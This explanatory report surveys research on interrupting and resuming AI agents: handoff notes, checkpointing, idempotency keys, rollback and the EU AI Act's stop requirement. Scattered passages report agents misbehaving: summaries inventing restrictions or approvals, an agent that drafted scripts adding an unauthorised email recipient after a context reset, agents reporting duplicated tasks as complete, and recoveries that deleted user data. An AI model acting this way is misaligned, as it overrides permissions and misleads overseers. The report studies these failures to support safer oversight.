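The agents in those tests kept their own context while someone corrected or advised them. After a stop, the agent that resumes the task may have much less context, because the user might come back the next day in a new session or switch to another model. The new agent has the files as the old one left them, plus whatever record of the work someone passes on. That record could be a summary, a note with fixed fields, or the full history of messages, tool calls and results.

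Giving the agent its full history worked best in some studies and worst in another, so a fuller record is not always better.

### Resuming with and without a record

*ContinuityBench* (ICML 2026) tests how agents resume interrupted tasks, using three existing benchmarks: tau-bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer; AppWorld, where it operates simulated everyday apps; and TerminalBench, where it works at a command line. The researchers first let an agent work without interruption, then stopped it at set points and had it resume the half-finished task, with files and services as they were when it stopped. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash each resumed with no earlier context, with a structured summary, or with the summary plus the full history of actions.

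Interruption lowered average success from 41.7% to 28.0%, a drop of about a third. This may overstate the effect of an ordinary pause, because the 28.0% may include runs that resumed with no context, and few users would restart an agent that way on purpose. The abstract doesn't specify whether those runs are included. If they are, with equal weight, and they succeeded 20% of the time, for example, then the runs with a record would average 32%, and a pause with a record would lower success by about 10 points instead of 14.

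The summary alone beat the summary plus history in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and interruption. This is weak evidence that adding the history does harm, because if the two were equally good, the summary alone would still win 11 or more of 18 comparisons about a quarter of the time by chance. The result is better evidence that adding the history didn't help much.

The researchers found three kinds of failure in the resumed runs, which they named conversational frame drift, recovery churn and over-steering from richer context. Going by the names, frame drift probably means that the agent loses its place in a conversation, for instance by asking a customer for an order number they have already given. Churn would mean checking and redoing finished steps, such as converting files 1 to 16 again in the 40-file task. Over-steering would mean following the old record too closely, so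 the agent might carry on with a plan that the record shows isn't working.

### Taking over a coding task

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measured how much work an agent has to repeat when it takes over an interrupted task. The researchers gave the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. They interrupted it at three points: after its first edit to the source code, after the next test result, and after its first edit in response to a failed test. Not every run reached the third point, so the 75 tasks produced 181 interruptions.

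Qwen itself, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2 each took over four times from each of these points, with a different record each time, for a total of 724 takeovers per model. Once, the model got only the repository, the folder of code as Qwen had left it. The other three times, it also got the full log, a prose summary, or a structured note with fixed fields. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the median number of events, where an event is one action by the model or one result from a tool.

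| Record | Qwen: solved | Events | Gemma: solved | Events | Devstral: solved | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository only | 46.4% | 99 | 42.5% | 49 | 34.3% | 175 |
| Full log | 52.5% | 41 | 49.2% | 21 | 49.2% | 73 |
| Prose summary | 51.4% | 53 | 44.2% | 33 | 43.6% | 123 |
| Structured note | 50.8% | 55 | 43.6% | 39 | 44.8% | 125 |

Agents that took over a task with any kind of record of the earlier work needed 20% to 59% fewer events than those given only the repository. Their prompts also used 42% to 63% fewer tokens in total, the units of text that models read and providers charge for. The gains in solved tasks were smaller. All three models solved significantly more tasks with the full log, but only Devstral did with either kind of note.

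The full log also took fewer prompt tokens overall than its length suggests, because successors with the log made far fewer requests. The log brought the first prompt to a median of 87,000 characters, about nine times as long as with a note, and the harness sends this text again with every request. Devstral used 1.66 million prompt tokens with the log, 2.30 million with either note, and 3.94 million with neither. For Qwen, the summary used the fewest tokens.

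In 61 of the 181 cases, the interrupted agent had already fixed the bug, and the successor only had to avoid breaking the fix. These cases account for much of the gain in solved tasks. Devstral solved 17 more tasks with a summary than with the repository alone, and 13 of those 17 were already fixed when it took over. It broke 14 of the 61 working fixes without a record, but only one with a summary.

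On the 110 tasks that still needed work, the records helped less. Devstral's successes rose from 15 to 27 with the full log and to 18 with a summary. Gemma's rose from 19 to 26 with the log, but fell to 17 with a summary and 18 with a structured note. No model solved more than 31 of the 110, whatever record it received.

A record of the earlier agent's work helped most after a failed test. The agent resuming the task can't tell from the code alone what the earlier agent tested, what failed, or which edit was a response to the failure. Devstral solved 38.7% of these cases with the full log, compared with 19.4% with only the repository.

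KC and Budathoki also read individual runs and found cases that favored each format. In one, only the successor with the full log fixed the bug. In another, only the structured note worked, because it identified the bug, named the relevant test and recorded a doubt about the partial fix. In a third, the structured note failed because it left the result of the last test unclear, while the log and the summary both led to a fix.

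### Inheriting a failed attempt

People sometimes interrupt an agent because its run is going badly, so the record contains mostly mistakes. Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, tested this case in *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025). It had a weak model, gpt-4o-mini, attempt command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, then gave only the failed attempts to stronger models to try to finish.

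Five models averaged 26.3% on Terminal-Bench from a clean start, but 11.2% when they took over tasks that gpt-4o-mini had failed. Some of that drop may come from the choice of tasks, because the 26.3% may also cover easier tasks that gpt-4o-mini could solve. The ranking of the models changed too, which is harder to explain by task difficulty alone. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first from a clean start and third when taking over, while GPT-5 scored only 20.2% from a clean start but ranked first when taking over. The *Recovery-Bench* abstract from NeurIPS 2025 treats recovery as a separate ability for this reason.

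Letta then varied what the rescuing model received. Models did best with only the files and other leftovers of the failed attempt, worse with a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full history. Handoff Debt found the opposite order, with no record worst and the full log usually best.

The record of a failed run may be more useful after some processing. *Debugging the Debuggers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues) describes a system that organizes the data from a failed run into evidence, derives a diagnosis, and uses it to give the next attempt limited guidance. The agent making that attempt then gets an account of what went wrong, instead of a transcript in which the wrong steps look much like the right ones.

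### Why the full history helps in some tests and not in others

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an agent resumes a task from a compressed history. It used tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three. Each run was stopped partway, one of twelve models compressed the history to a tenth of its length, and the original agent continued from the compressed version. Average success fell from 100% to 56.7%. With the best compressor, Claude Opus 5, it was 68.5%.

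These figures are probably too pessimistic for everyday compaction. A ten percent limit is severe, especially for the coding tasks, where the histories were short and the summaries had to fit in a few hundred tokens. The agent also got only as many further actions as the original run had used, so a sound but slower continuation counted as a failure.

The differences between kinds of task are more informative. The table shows the percentage of each kind solved, averaged over the twelve compressors where the agent had a summary.

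| Point of interruption | Web search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, files but no summary | Coding, original files and no summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the run | 52.9 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 48.5 |
| 50% | 42.6 | 72.7 | 58.1 | 35.5 |
| 75% | 34.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 | 15.6 |

A late interruption did more harm in web searches and less in coding. A coding agent's progress is largely in the files, so the agent that resumes the task can see most of it without a summary. Evidence from a web search exists only in the context, and a lot of it has built up by the 75% mark. Even in coding, where a summary added nothing at the 25% mark, it added about 14 points at the two later marks, since files don't show which approaches the agent had rejected.

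The 40-file task is closer to coding, because a successor can see which files are in the new format. But no file contains the discovery about the order of day and month, so that discovery is closer to search evidence.

But the location of progress can't explain the whole disagreement, because Handoff Debt and Recovery-Bench both used tasks whose progress is mainly in files and reached opposite results. The quality of the history more likely explains that difference. In Handoff Debt, KC and Budathoki stopped runs early, often before much had gone wrong, and a third of the runs had already succeeded. In Recovery-Bench, Letta passed on only complete failures by a much weaker model.

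A history with mistakes in it isn't necessarily harmful, though, because the full log helped Devstral most right after a failed test. Those logs recorded the failure as a test result, and the agent had begun to respond to it. Many of gpt-4o-mini's mistakes may have had no such evidence beside them, and a successor has little reason to doubt a wrong step that is stated confidently.

The instructions that accompany the record may also matter. Handoff Debt told every successor to treat the record as "historical notes from the previous agent, not ground truth", inspect the repository before editing, and keep existing changes if they already solved the task. These instructions could protect against over-steering, and should help most with a full log, which contains the most outdated statements. KC and Budathoki used the same instructions with all four records, so their results don't measure the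 instructions' effect. Rerunning the full-log takeovers without the instructions would measure it for full logs.

The studies also test slightly different things. Handoff Debt replaces the summary with the log, while ContinuityBench always gives the successor the summary and tests adding the log to it. If the summary already holds most of what the successor needs, adding the log does little except make the handoff longer.

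Differences between models seem less important. One might suspect that only small open-weight models need the full log, but Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, found that six varied models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, all continued best from the full history. The researchers wrote 739 short synthetic tasks in which a model takes over a conversation, an order in an online shop, or a report on unfinished file work. A task counted as passed if the model met every requirement, such as keeping the user's earlier choices and not repeating a finished operation. GPT-5.4 passed these shares of the tasks:

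| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Prose summary | 42.8% |
| End of the transcript, word for word | 44.7% |
| Structured state (facts, commitments, past actions, remaining work) | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
| The correct current state, supplied by the researchers | 85.3% |

The last two rows are the most useful for judging handoff notes. The full history contains everything that happened, but the successor has to work out the current state from it and often gets this wrong. A completely accurate note would therefore work much better than the full history. The notes in the experiment didn't, probably because GPT-4.1, an older model, wrote them and left things out or got them wrong.

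The advantage of structured state over the other short records is also less certain than it looks. When Li and colleagues added the requirement that the model report an order's status correctly, five of the six models passed fewer tasks with structured state than with the end of the transcript, although most of those differences could be due to chance.

The studies suggest that after an ordinary pause, an agent should get the full history, if it fits in the context, with a short statement of the current state on top. After a run that went wrong, it is probably better to start a fresh context with a note on what failed and why. The logs in Handoff Debt came from fairly short runs. The full history of a longer run often can't be passed on, because a day's work can produce far more text than a model can read at once.

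### Compaction, progress files and commits

When the history doesn't fit in the context window, the harness can compact it and let the agent continue, or the user can start a new session from notes. Compaction keeps the general course of the conversation but can drop instructions, as happened when Summer Yue's agent was working on her inbox. A new session leaves out the earlier failed attempts, but the agent has only the information in the notes.

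Both approaches work better if the important parts are stored outside the conversation. *When an AI agent runs out of context* (alokrm, 2026), a guide based on OpenAI and Anthropic documentation, recommends keeping instructions and verified task state in a separate record, compacting only the narrative, and fetching evidence again when the next step needs it. It also advises making the switch before a large read or a new phase of work, while there is still room to do it well. According to Thomas Digital, Anthropic's advice from September 2025 is similar and includes compaction, notes in external memory, and keeping pointers to documents in the context instead of their full text.

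The simplest such record is a progress file that the agent updates as it works. For the 40 files, it could have one line per file and a few lines for anything the agent learned along the way. Newer Claude models don't keep a written to-do list by default, so a user who wants one has to ask for it.

Version control, the software that programmers use to track changes, provides a second record. A commit is a saved snapshot of all the files with a short message. If the agent commits after finishing each file, a successor finds 16 commits, and the half-written file 17 shows up as the only change since the last one. The commit messages can also record the reasons for each change, which the files don't show.

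Commits also help a successor tell when notes are out of date. In the personal blog post *Handover*, brownlittlefish points out that a summary reads the same on Friday as it did on Tuesday, even if 40 commits have landed in between. brownlittlefish proposes giving each note a short header with the identifier of the commit at which the note was true, the first action to take and a command that checks the work. A successor can compare that identifier with the current one to see what has changed.

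When several agents share a task, a progress file in one agent's folder may not be enough. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) describes a shared task board at Corvic, a company that makes data tools. Each task has a few exact fields, such as its status and who is responsible, and free text that only language models read. An agent that has to wait for a slow process writes a note to itself in the task and ends its turn, and a message wakes it when the process finishes. In a small simulated test, such a note could replace the agent's history only if it listed the facts the agent would need.

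### When the record is wrong

A successor that relies on a note also inherits the note's errors. Hunt and colleagues looked at 16 real delegations on their board. Three had failed, and the board recorded all three as done. A successor that trusted the status field would have skipped those three.

Errors about permission can do more damage. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested whether agents writing summaries include rules that nobody gave them. In made-up tasks with a known list of permissions, two open-weight models invented a restriction in 1.2% and 2.4% of their summaries, and an approval in 0.1% and 1.3%. These rates are low, but a long task may go through many summaries. The invented approvals also changed what successor agents did. When Chu replaced the approvals with neutral text and reran those agents, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs.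 In a later set of 48 runs, they fell only from 17 to 11.

Many of the invented restrictions seem to have started with a vague sentence in the instructions, "Some actions need approval." The agent reasoned that an action might need approval, and this guess became a rule in the summary. Chu replaced the sentence with one that explained where such requirements come from. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction then fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. The agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.

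An agent can also lose the task itself. *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) quotes an OpenAI report of 17 October 2026 on one of its internal agents. After its context was reset, the agent pursued an unrelated malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an outgoing message, but never ran them. Zava recommends that the harness reload the task and its permissions after every reset or compaction, before the agent can use another tool.

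Even a correct record can fail to change what the successor does. Li and colleagues examined 114 continuations in which a structured note plainly stated that an address change was complete. In two of them, the successor changed the address again. Repeating the address change did no harm, but repeating a payment would. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) found 27 public accounts of agents in real use resuming from a saved state, and only one described a full recovery. However, people whose agents resume without trouble have little reason to write about it.

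### A note for the 40 files

The table shows a handoff note for the 40-file task at the moment the user pressed stop, during the rewrite of file 17. In this example, the agent had committed each file after finishing it. Most of the fields correspond to those in KC and Budathoki's structured notes; the fields for permissions, outside actions and the commit are additions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
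| Request, in the user's words | "Convert these 40 configuration files to the new format. Keep the comments, and test as you go." |
| True as of | Commit 7c41e0a, which contains the new versions of files 1–16 |
| Finished | Files 1–4, 6–8 and 10–16, awaiting a test result |
| Needs redoing | Files 5 and 9, which have day and month swapped |
| Half finished | File 17. The command stopped partway. The commit has the original. |
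| Not started | Files 18–40 |
| Learned | The old format puts the day before the month. File 17 contains the date 23/04, which rules out the other order. |
| Still running at the stop | A test of files 1–16. No result yet. Look for its report before starting another. |
| Actions outside the folder | One progress comment on the issue tracker. Do not post it again. |
| Approvals | None beyond the request. The user has not mentioned publishing the files. |
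| Unsure | Whether the test checks dates. If not, a pass says nothing about files 5 and 9. |
| Next action | Compare file 17 with the original in the commit, and convert it again from the original. |

The request is in the user's own words because a paraphrase could drop the part about comments or add a rule the user never gave. The entry for the test states that there is no result yet, since one of KC and Budathoki's structured notes failed because its test status was unclear. The entry on dates includes the evidence, so a successor can check the entry in a few seconds instead of trusting it.

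Software can fill in some of these fields more reliably than a model. The harness can look up the latest commit, which files have changed since, and which processes it started. KC and Budathoki used software to fill in the changed files and the latest test result, and had the model write only the fields that need judgement, such as findings and remaining uncertainties.

Those fields need to be filled in before the agent's reasoning is lost. When the user pressed stop, the discovery about the dates existed only in that reasoning. A different model may be unable to read it, so a user who plans to switch models should ask the original model for the note first. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the message asking for the note erases the reasoning, so the discovery survives only if the agent wrote it in a progress file before starting on file 17.

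## How can files, processes and outside actions be restored or safely continued?

Even an accurate handoff note only describes the world the agent was working in. If the server that hosts the agent shuts down overnight, the saved conversation still shows a test running on the first 16 files, but the process no longer exists. Conversely, if a user rewinds the conversation to before the agent paid an invoice, the model has no record of the payment, although the money has left the account.

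*Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Software can always cut the agent's context back to an earlier point, but it can reverse only some of the agent's changes to the world. Files and running processes in a sandbox are fairly easy to restore, because whoever runs the sandbox can save copies of them. Restoring the sandbox does not undo payments, emails or comments on an issue tracker.

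### Saving the machine as well as the conversation

*Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could finish a task after a crash if only part of its earlier state was restored. The test used 50 command-line tasks that the agent had already solved, with one crash at a random point in each run. The agent solved 28% of the tasks when only the conversation was restored, and 34% when the files were restored too. Neither method restored running processes, such as a server the agent had started earlier. When the agent started again from nothing, it solved every task but took about 1.5 times as long.

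A system can save all files and process memory after each pass through the agent loop, but saving the memory can take longer than the pass itself. Copying files takes about 20 milliseconds. When 64 sandboxes on one machine each saved a gigabyte of process memory at the same time, it took 47 seconds, while the median pass lasted only 3.3 seconds.

Crab, which Wu and colleagues built, saves only what has changed. It detects changes by monitoring the operating system, because it can't identify them from the tool calls. Most of those calls run shell commands, and a command such as `python script.py` might edit files, start a server or just print a number. After each pass, Crab checks which files have changed since the last save, which processes have started or ended, and whether any running process has written to its memory. It ignores temporary files that the agent has created and deleted since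 that save. Crab then saves the files, the processes, both or neither.

Crab saves the state while the model is producing its next reply. If the reply arrives first, Crab holds it back until the save is complete, so the agent never builds on a state that Crab could not restore. Between 70% and 87% of passes needed no save. Crab missed no changes in 2,063 hand-labelled passes.

The main test used 100 solved tasks for each of three agents, with one crash per task. The table shows the percentage of runs that still ended correctly.

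| What the system restored | Claude Code, command-line tasks | iFlow, command-line tasks | SWE-agent, software bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 13 | 8 | 9 |
| Conversation and files | 28 | 42 | 100 |
| What Crab saved | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Restoring files alone was enough for the bug-fixing tasks because only the final code counted. Crab's runs took at most 1.9% longer than runs without a crash, even with 96 sandboxes on one machine. Saving everything after every pass made runs up to 3.8 times as long.

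The gap in the table is probably wider than it would be in practice. The main test replayed recorded actions, so no model was running that could restart a missing server. In the smaller test, restoring only the conversation worked for 6% of tasks under replay and 28% with a live model. The crashes also destroyed the sandbox, whereas a user who presses Escape on a laptop still has the files and most of the processes. Crab's results apply more directly to hosted agents whose sandbox shuts down while the user is away.

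Crab can't make actions that reach outside the sandbox safe to repeat. If a crash interrupts a command from an agent running outside the sandbox, Crab restores the sandbox to its state before the command and sends the command again. This works for file changes, because the restored copy has no trace of the first attempt. But if the command had already emailed a customer, the customer would get two emails.

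### Continuing from a log

When an agent runs inside the sandbox, it can be a step behind its files after being restored. If its last action added a "b" to a file containing "a", repeating that action would give "abb". Crab avoids this by giving the agent earlier replies from a log until it catches up, without rerunning the finished actions.

**Durable execution** builds the whole program around such a log. The program runs each operation as a separate step and saves the result as soon as the step finishes. After a stop, the program starts again from its first line, but it reuses saved results instead of repeating those steps. When it reaches the first step without a saved result, it executes that step.

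The log of an agent that pays invoices might hold the model's decision to look up an invoice, the invoice itself, and the model's decision to pay it. When the harness restarts, it reads those three entries and goes straight to the payment. The log has to include the model's decisions because the model may answer differently if asked the same question again. For the same reason, Restate's *Durable Steps* tells developers to wrap every unpredictable operation in a step, including calling a database and creating random identifiers.

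How much work an agent repeats after an interruption depends on the size of its steps. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, divides a program into steps called nodes. LangChain says that when a program resumes after pausing for human input, the interrupted node restarts from its beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. A node that posts a comment and then asks for approval would post the comment twice. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause or in a separate node. It also recommends rechecking prices, stock and policies after a long pause, since they may have changed.

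Developers can also wrap an operation in a LangGraph "task" so that the framework saves its result. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested this with simple programs that used no language model. LangGraph 1.2.9 reused the results of finished tasks after a pause for input, but ran finished tasks again after a crash, contrary to its documentation. CrewAI, another framework, also repeated completed work that it should have skipped according to its documentation.

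Khan also answered yes to an approval request, then went back to the saved request and answered no, but LangGraph still acted on the earlier yes. When several processes answered the same request at once, the approved action ran once for nearly every process. A person who approves one payment from both a phone and a laptop could conceivably trigger two payments.

Some frameworks, such as Cloudflare's agent framework, treat an unfinished step more cautiously. Cloudflare's framework keeps the partial text of an interrupted reply, then continues or retries the reply. If the record contains a tool call without a result, the framework marks the call as an error so that the model doesn't silently run it again. This is safer than leaving the result missing, but it could mislead the model if the action succeeded.

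An unfinished step may also still be running. According to Restate, if its server loses contact with a program in the middle of a step, the server starts a new attempt while the old one runs to the end. Restate discards the old attempt's result, but any request the old attempt sends still goes out.

### The payment that was missing from the log

Suppose an agent is paying Bob $500, and someone stops it after the bank makes the transfer but before the harness saves the receipt. The log has no record of a finished payment, so when the agent resumes, the harness pays again and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

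Writing "paid" in the log before sending the request doesn't fix this, because a stop between the two would leave Bob unpaid. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets developers choose which error to risk. By default, it reruns an interrupted step. For card charges and one-off text messages, it recommends a mode that runs the step at most once, so an interruption can leave a customer uncharged.

A unique **request key**, which programmers call an idempotency key, avoids both errors if the bank supports it. The harness creates a key for the payment and saves it before sending anything. The bank stores the key with the transfer. If another request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the first receipt and moves no money.

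| | No key | Key saved by the harness | New key made by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | $500 | $500, key K1 | $500, key K1 |
| Bank's response | Pays | Pays and stores K1 | Pays and stores K1 |
| Request after resuming | $500 | $500, key K1 | $500, key K2 |
| Bank's response | Pays again | Returns the first receipt | Pays again |
| Bob receives | $1,000 | $500 | $1,000 |

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the case in the last column, using Claude Code with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that recognised repeated keys. The model made up a key for each transfer. When the researchers restored the agent to a checkpoint before the transfer, it made a new key, and the bank treated the request as a new payment. This happened in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the model's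 output isn't a reliable fix, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

Software could instead compute the key from the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. But a model may write "Invoice 4471" in the payment note the first time and "Payment for invoice 4471" the second time, which gives the same payment two different keys. An identical request sent after a long pause also gets a different key, because it falls in a different time window. If the key left out the note and the time, two separate payments of $500 to Bob would share a key and the bank would ignore the second.

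The harness can avoid all this if the log contains the model's exact request, because it can resend that request without calling the model again. If the model has to write a new request, the system must determine whether it is for the same payment. Zheng and colleagues propose using a second model for this, which would ignore differences in identifiers and times but not in the amount or the recipient. If the payment is the same, the agent would get the saved receipt; otherwise, the system would block the payment until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. They haven't built this yet, and the second model could make mistakes.

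### Checking before trying again

An agent could also check whether the payment went through before sending it again. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested this at Microsoft in 25,930 runs across nine models, using simulated services such as billing, email and posting. When an action had succeeded and only the confirmation was missing, the six strongest models almost always checked first, and they repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs.

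Li proves that checking cannot fully solve this when there is no known limit on how late a request can arrive. Suppose a payment request times out at noon. It may have been lost, or it may go through at 12:10, and until then the account looks the same in both cases. An agent that always gets lost payments through by 12:05 must send a second request by then, so it will also send one when the first is just late.

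Waiting longer before checking helps, but slowly. With delays of up to two hours, a policy of waiting an hour before checking gave the right result in 84% of runs. When every action had a request key and software attached the keys, 94% of runs gave the right result, and runs took 1.5 simulated minutes on average instead of 50. Across the main experiments, offering keys on every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. Agents never caused a duplicate in the 432 attempts where they sent a delayed request again with its original key. Two agents changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1", and both caused a duplicate.

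These tests used network failures, but a person who presses stop while a request is in transit creates the same uncertainty. The user may not learn about a duplicate, because agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs that had one.

Errors in the agent's own code cause similar trouble. Trofimov and Novikov (*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, 2026) studied recorded runs in which a block of code failed after some of its actions had already taken effect. They estimate that about a quarter of the recoveries did harm (95% interval: 16% to 34%). Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action. The rest deleted something that belonged to the user or did something new and wrong, such as ordering the wrong product. A request key can't prevent a wrong order that the agent places for the first time.

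Trofimov and Novikov also had a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, label its own operations. This made no clear difference in 17 test cases. Three times, their software flagged a label that the model had reused with different details, and each time the model switched to a new label. Labels computed from each operation's content would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But they would also have matched necessary actions in 30 recoveries, such as putting a product back in a shopping cart after emptying it.

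Li's agents were much better at keeping their keys. Most were stronger models, and they were repeating a single call whose key was still in their context. Gpt-oss-20b was rewriting whole blocks of code, and in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the restore had removed the key from the context. Storing the key in the harness is therefore safer than relying on the model to reproduce it.

### Rolling back, compensating or finishing first

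**Rollback** returns files or processes to a saved copy. It exactly restores everything the copy covers, but discards any good work done since the copy was made. For example, if the user has fixed file 3 by hand since then, a full restore would undo that fix.

Wu and colleagues estimated how much time a rollback tool would save agents. In one run, an agent had to start a virtual machine and spent almost a third of its time cleaning up after its own mistakes. Replacing each clean-up with a one-second restore would have shortened the run from 434 seconds to 307. In a second run, the saving would have been only 3%. These estimates come from recorded runs, so they assume that the agent would have known when to roll back.

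**Compensation** uses a second action to make up for the first, such as a refund for a payment. Database researchers developed the idea in 1987 under the name "saga". Each step of a long job has an action that offsets it, and after a failure the system runs these offsetting actions in reverse order. An agent that has booked a flight and then a hotel would cancel the hotel first, then the flight.

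Compensation rarely restores the original situation completely. The hotel may charge a fee, and Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer still paid twice for a while. The system also has to know which actions took effect. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM, an earlier system, for relying on a language model to find the details that each compensating action needs, since the model may invent them. In some of the harmful recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov found, the agent tried to tidy up but emptied a cart that the user had filled before the run.

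**Finishing the current step** means the agent halts at the next point where its record is complete. Restate describes a coding agent in which a new message from the user cancels the running task. The cancellation takes effect at the task's next logged step, and the task then cleans up before the agent starts on the new message. This works well for a payment already on its way to the bank, because the receipt gets into the log. It works badly if the current step is the one the user wants to stop, such as a script that deletes hundreds of emails, so developers should keep destructive steps small.

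| Action under way at the stop | Best response | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting file 17 | Roll back to the last commit | Loses the converted half of the file |
| Starting a server in the sandbox | Roll back the files and processes | Needs a system that saves processes |
| Posting a comment on the issue tracker | Finish, then delete the comment if it was wrong | Colleagues may already have read it |
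| Paying an invoice | Finish and save the receipt, then ask for a refund if needed | The refund may be slow or incomplete |
| Emailing a customer | Finish and log it, then send a correction if needed | Nobody can unsend the email |

It is better to intervene before an irreversible action happens. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that holds back outside actions until it has checked the whole task, then releases them or rolls everything back. Chen reports fewer failures involving irreversible actions, with a modest increase in delays and approval prompts. If the user presses stop before the release, an email to a customer has not been sent and needs no correction. But the system can't hold that email until the end of the task if the agent needs the customer's answer to continue.

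The harness also needs a record of which actions are irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes labeling every tool call with how reversible it is. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would require explicit permission for any action whose effects can't be offset afterwards. Few systems can undo anything yet. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) offer any form of rollback.

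### What EU law requires of a stop

Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. Both requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". High-risk uses include screening job applicants, but a tool that converts configuration files would normally fall outside the rule.

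The rule doesn't apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late technical standards as one reason.

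Article 14 doesn't define a safe state. For an agent, it could reasonably mean that no record is half written, no background process is still acting, and someone can find out what happened to every request the agent sent. A button that kills every process at once could leave a record half written or make it impossible to find out what happened to a request. The standards may settle how much of this a provider has to guarantee.

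## Do the costs of interrupting lead people to supervise agents less?

If stopping an agent often ruins work that was going well, a sensible user will hesitate to stop it, and some runs that have gone wrong will continue to the end. Better ways of resuming a task could then improve supervision as well as save work. This depends on how far an interruption sets the work back, and on whether people avoid interrupting for that reason.

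### When an interruption pays

Suppose a user can't tell whether an agent has understood the task. The agent is on course with probability p. If it is on course and the user leaves it alone, it succeeds with probability s, and an interruption destroys a share L of that success. If it is off course, it succeeds with probability u without help and g with help. The chance of success without an interruption is

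ps + (1 − p)u,

and with an interruption it is

ps(1 − L) + (1 − p)g.

Interrupting therefore pays when

(1 − p)(g − u) > p·s·L.

The left side is the gain from rescuing runs that were going wrong, and the right side is the loss from disturbing runs that were going well.

This example uses illustrative values of p = 0.8, s = 0.7, g = 0.5 and u = 0.05, though g should be well above u because agents in InterruptBench did far better when they received a needed correction. The table compares L = 0.33, close to the average loss in ContinuityBench, with L = 0.1.

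| | L = 0.33 | L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from rescuing bad runs | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Loss from disturbing good runs | 0.185 | 0.056 |
| Success if the user leaves the agent alone | 57% | 57% |
| Success if the user interrupts | 48% | 60% |
| Interrupting pays if p is below | 66% | 87% |

The answer reverses if the agent resumes better after an interruption, even though the agent is no more likely to be on course and the user is no better at correcting it. With these numbers, the break-even point is a loss of about 16%.

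Users' beliefs about L also affect whether they interrupt. Someone who lost a lot of work with an older product may still expect an interruption to lose a third of the work. If the true loss is now a tenth, that person will wrongly avoid interrupting whenever the agent has between a 66% and an 87% chance of being on course.

The formula counts only whether the task succeeds, but an agent that is off course may also delete files or email the wrong customer. If an interruption would prevent that harm, the harm belongs on the left side of the formula. At L = 0.33, interrupting is worthwhile once the average harm from a bad run equals about half the value of a finished task.

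The formula also assumes that the user can't tell which runs are going wrong, but someone watching the agent often has some idea. Suppose the user interrupts 80% of the bad runs and 10% of the good ones. Even at L = 0.33, the gain is then 0.072 and the loss is 0.018. So when interruptions cause large losses, users do best to watch closely and interrupt selectively. But watching takes time, which the formula leaves out.

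Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modeled that time in *When Should Users Check?*. In their model, a user who checks the work either confirms that it is right so far or looks for the first mistake, explains the correction and waits while the agent redoes everything from there. If the agent makes a mistake at step 3 of 20, it has to redo 18 steps if the user checks at the end, but only three if the user checks after step 5. The model compares the time saved by checking earlier with the time each check takes.

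In a test with 48 people, checks placed by the model cut the average time per task by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The agents were simulations with fixed speed and accuracy, so a check could take time but could never make a good run go wrong, which means L was zero in the formula. With a real agent, the best schedule would probably have fewer checks, unless the agent resumed perfectly after each one.

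### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Claude Code users interrupt more often as they gain experience, with the rate rising from about 5% of turns to about 9%. If losing work put them off interrupting, the rate might instead fall as they learned how much work an interruption loses. Experienced users are also more likely to stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic found that new users let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions.

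The two trends are probably connected. Users who approve each action can redirect the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt. Once they turn off approval prompts, they can step in mainly by interrupting. The interruption rate could rise even if they watch the agent no more closely than before. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Users who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who kept using the product, perhaps because interruptions had caused them little trouble.

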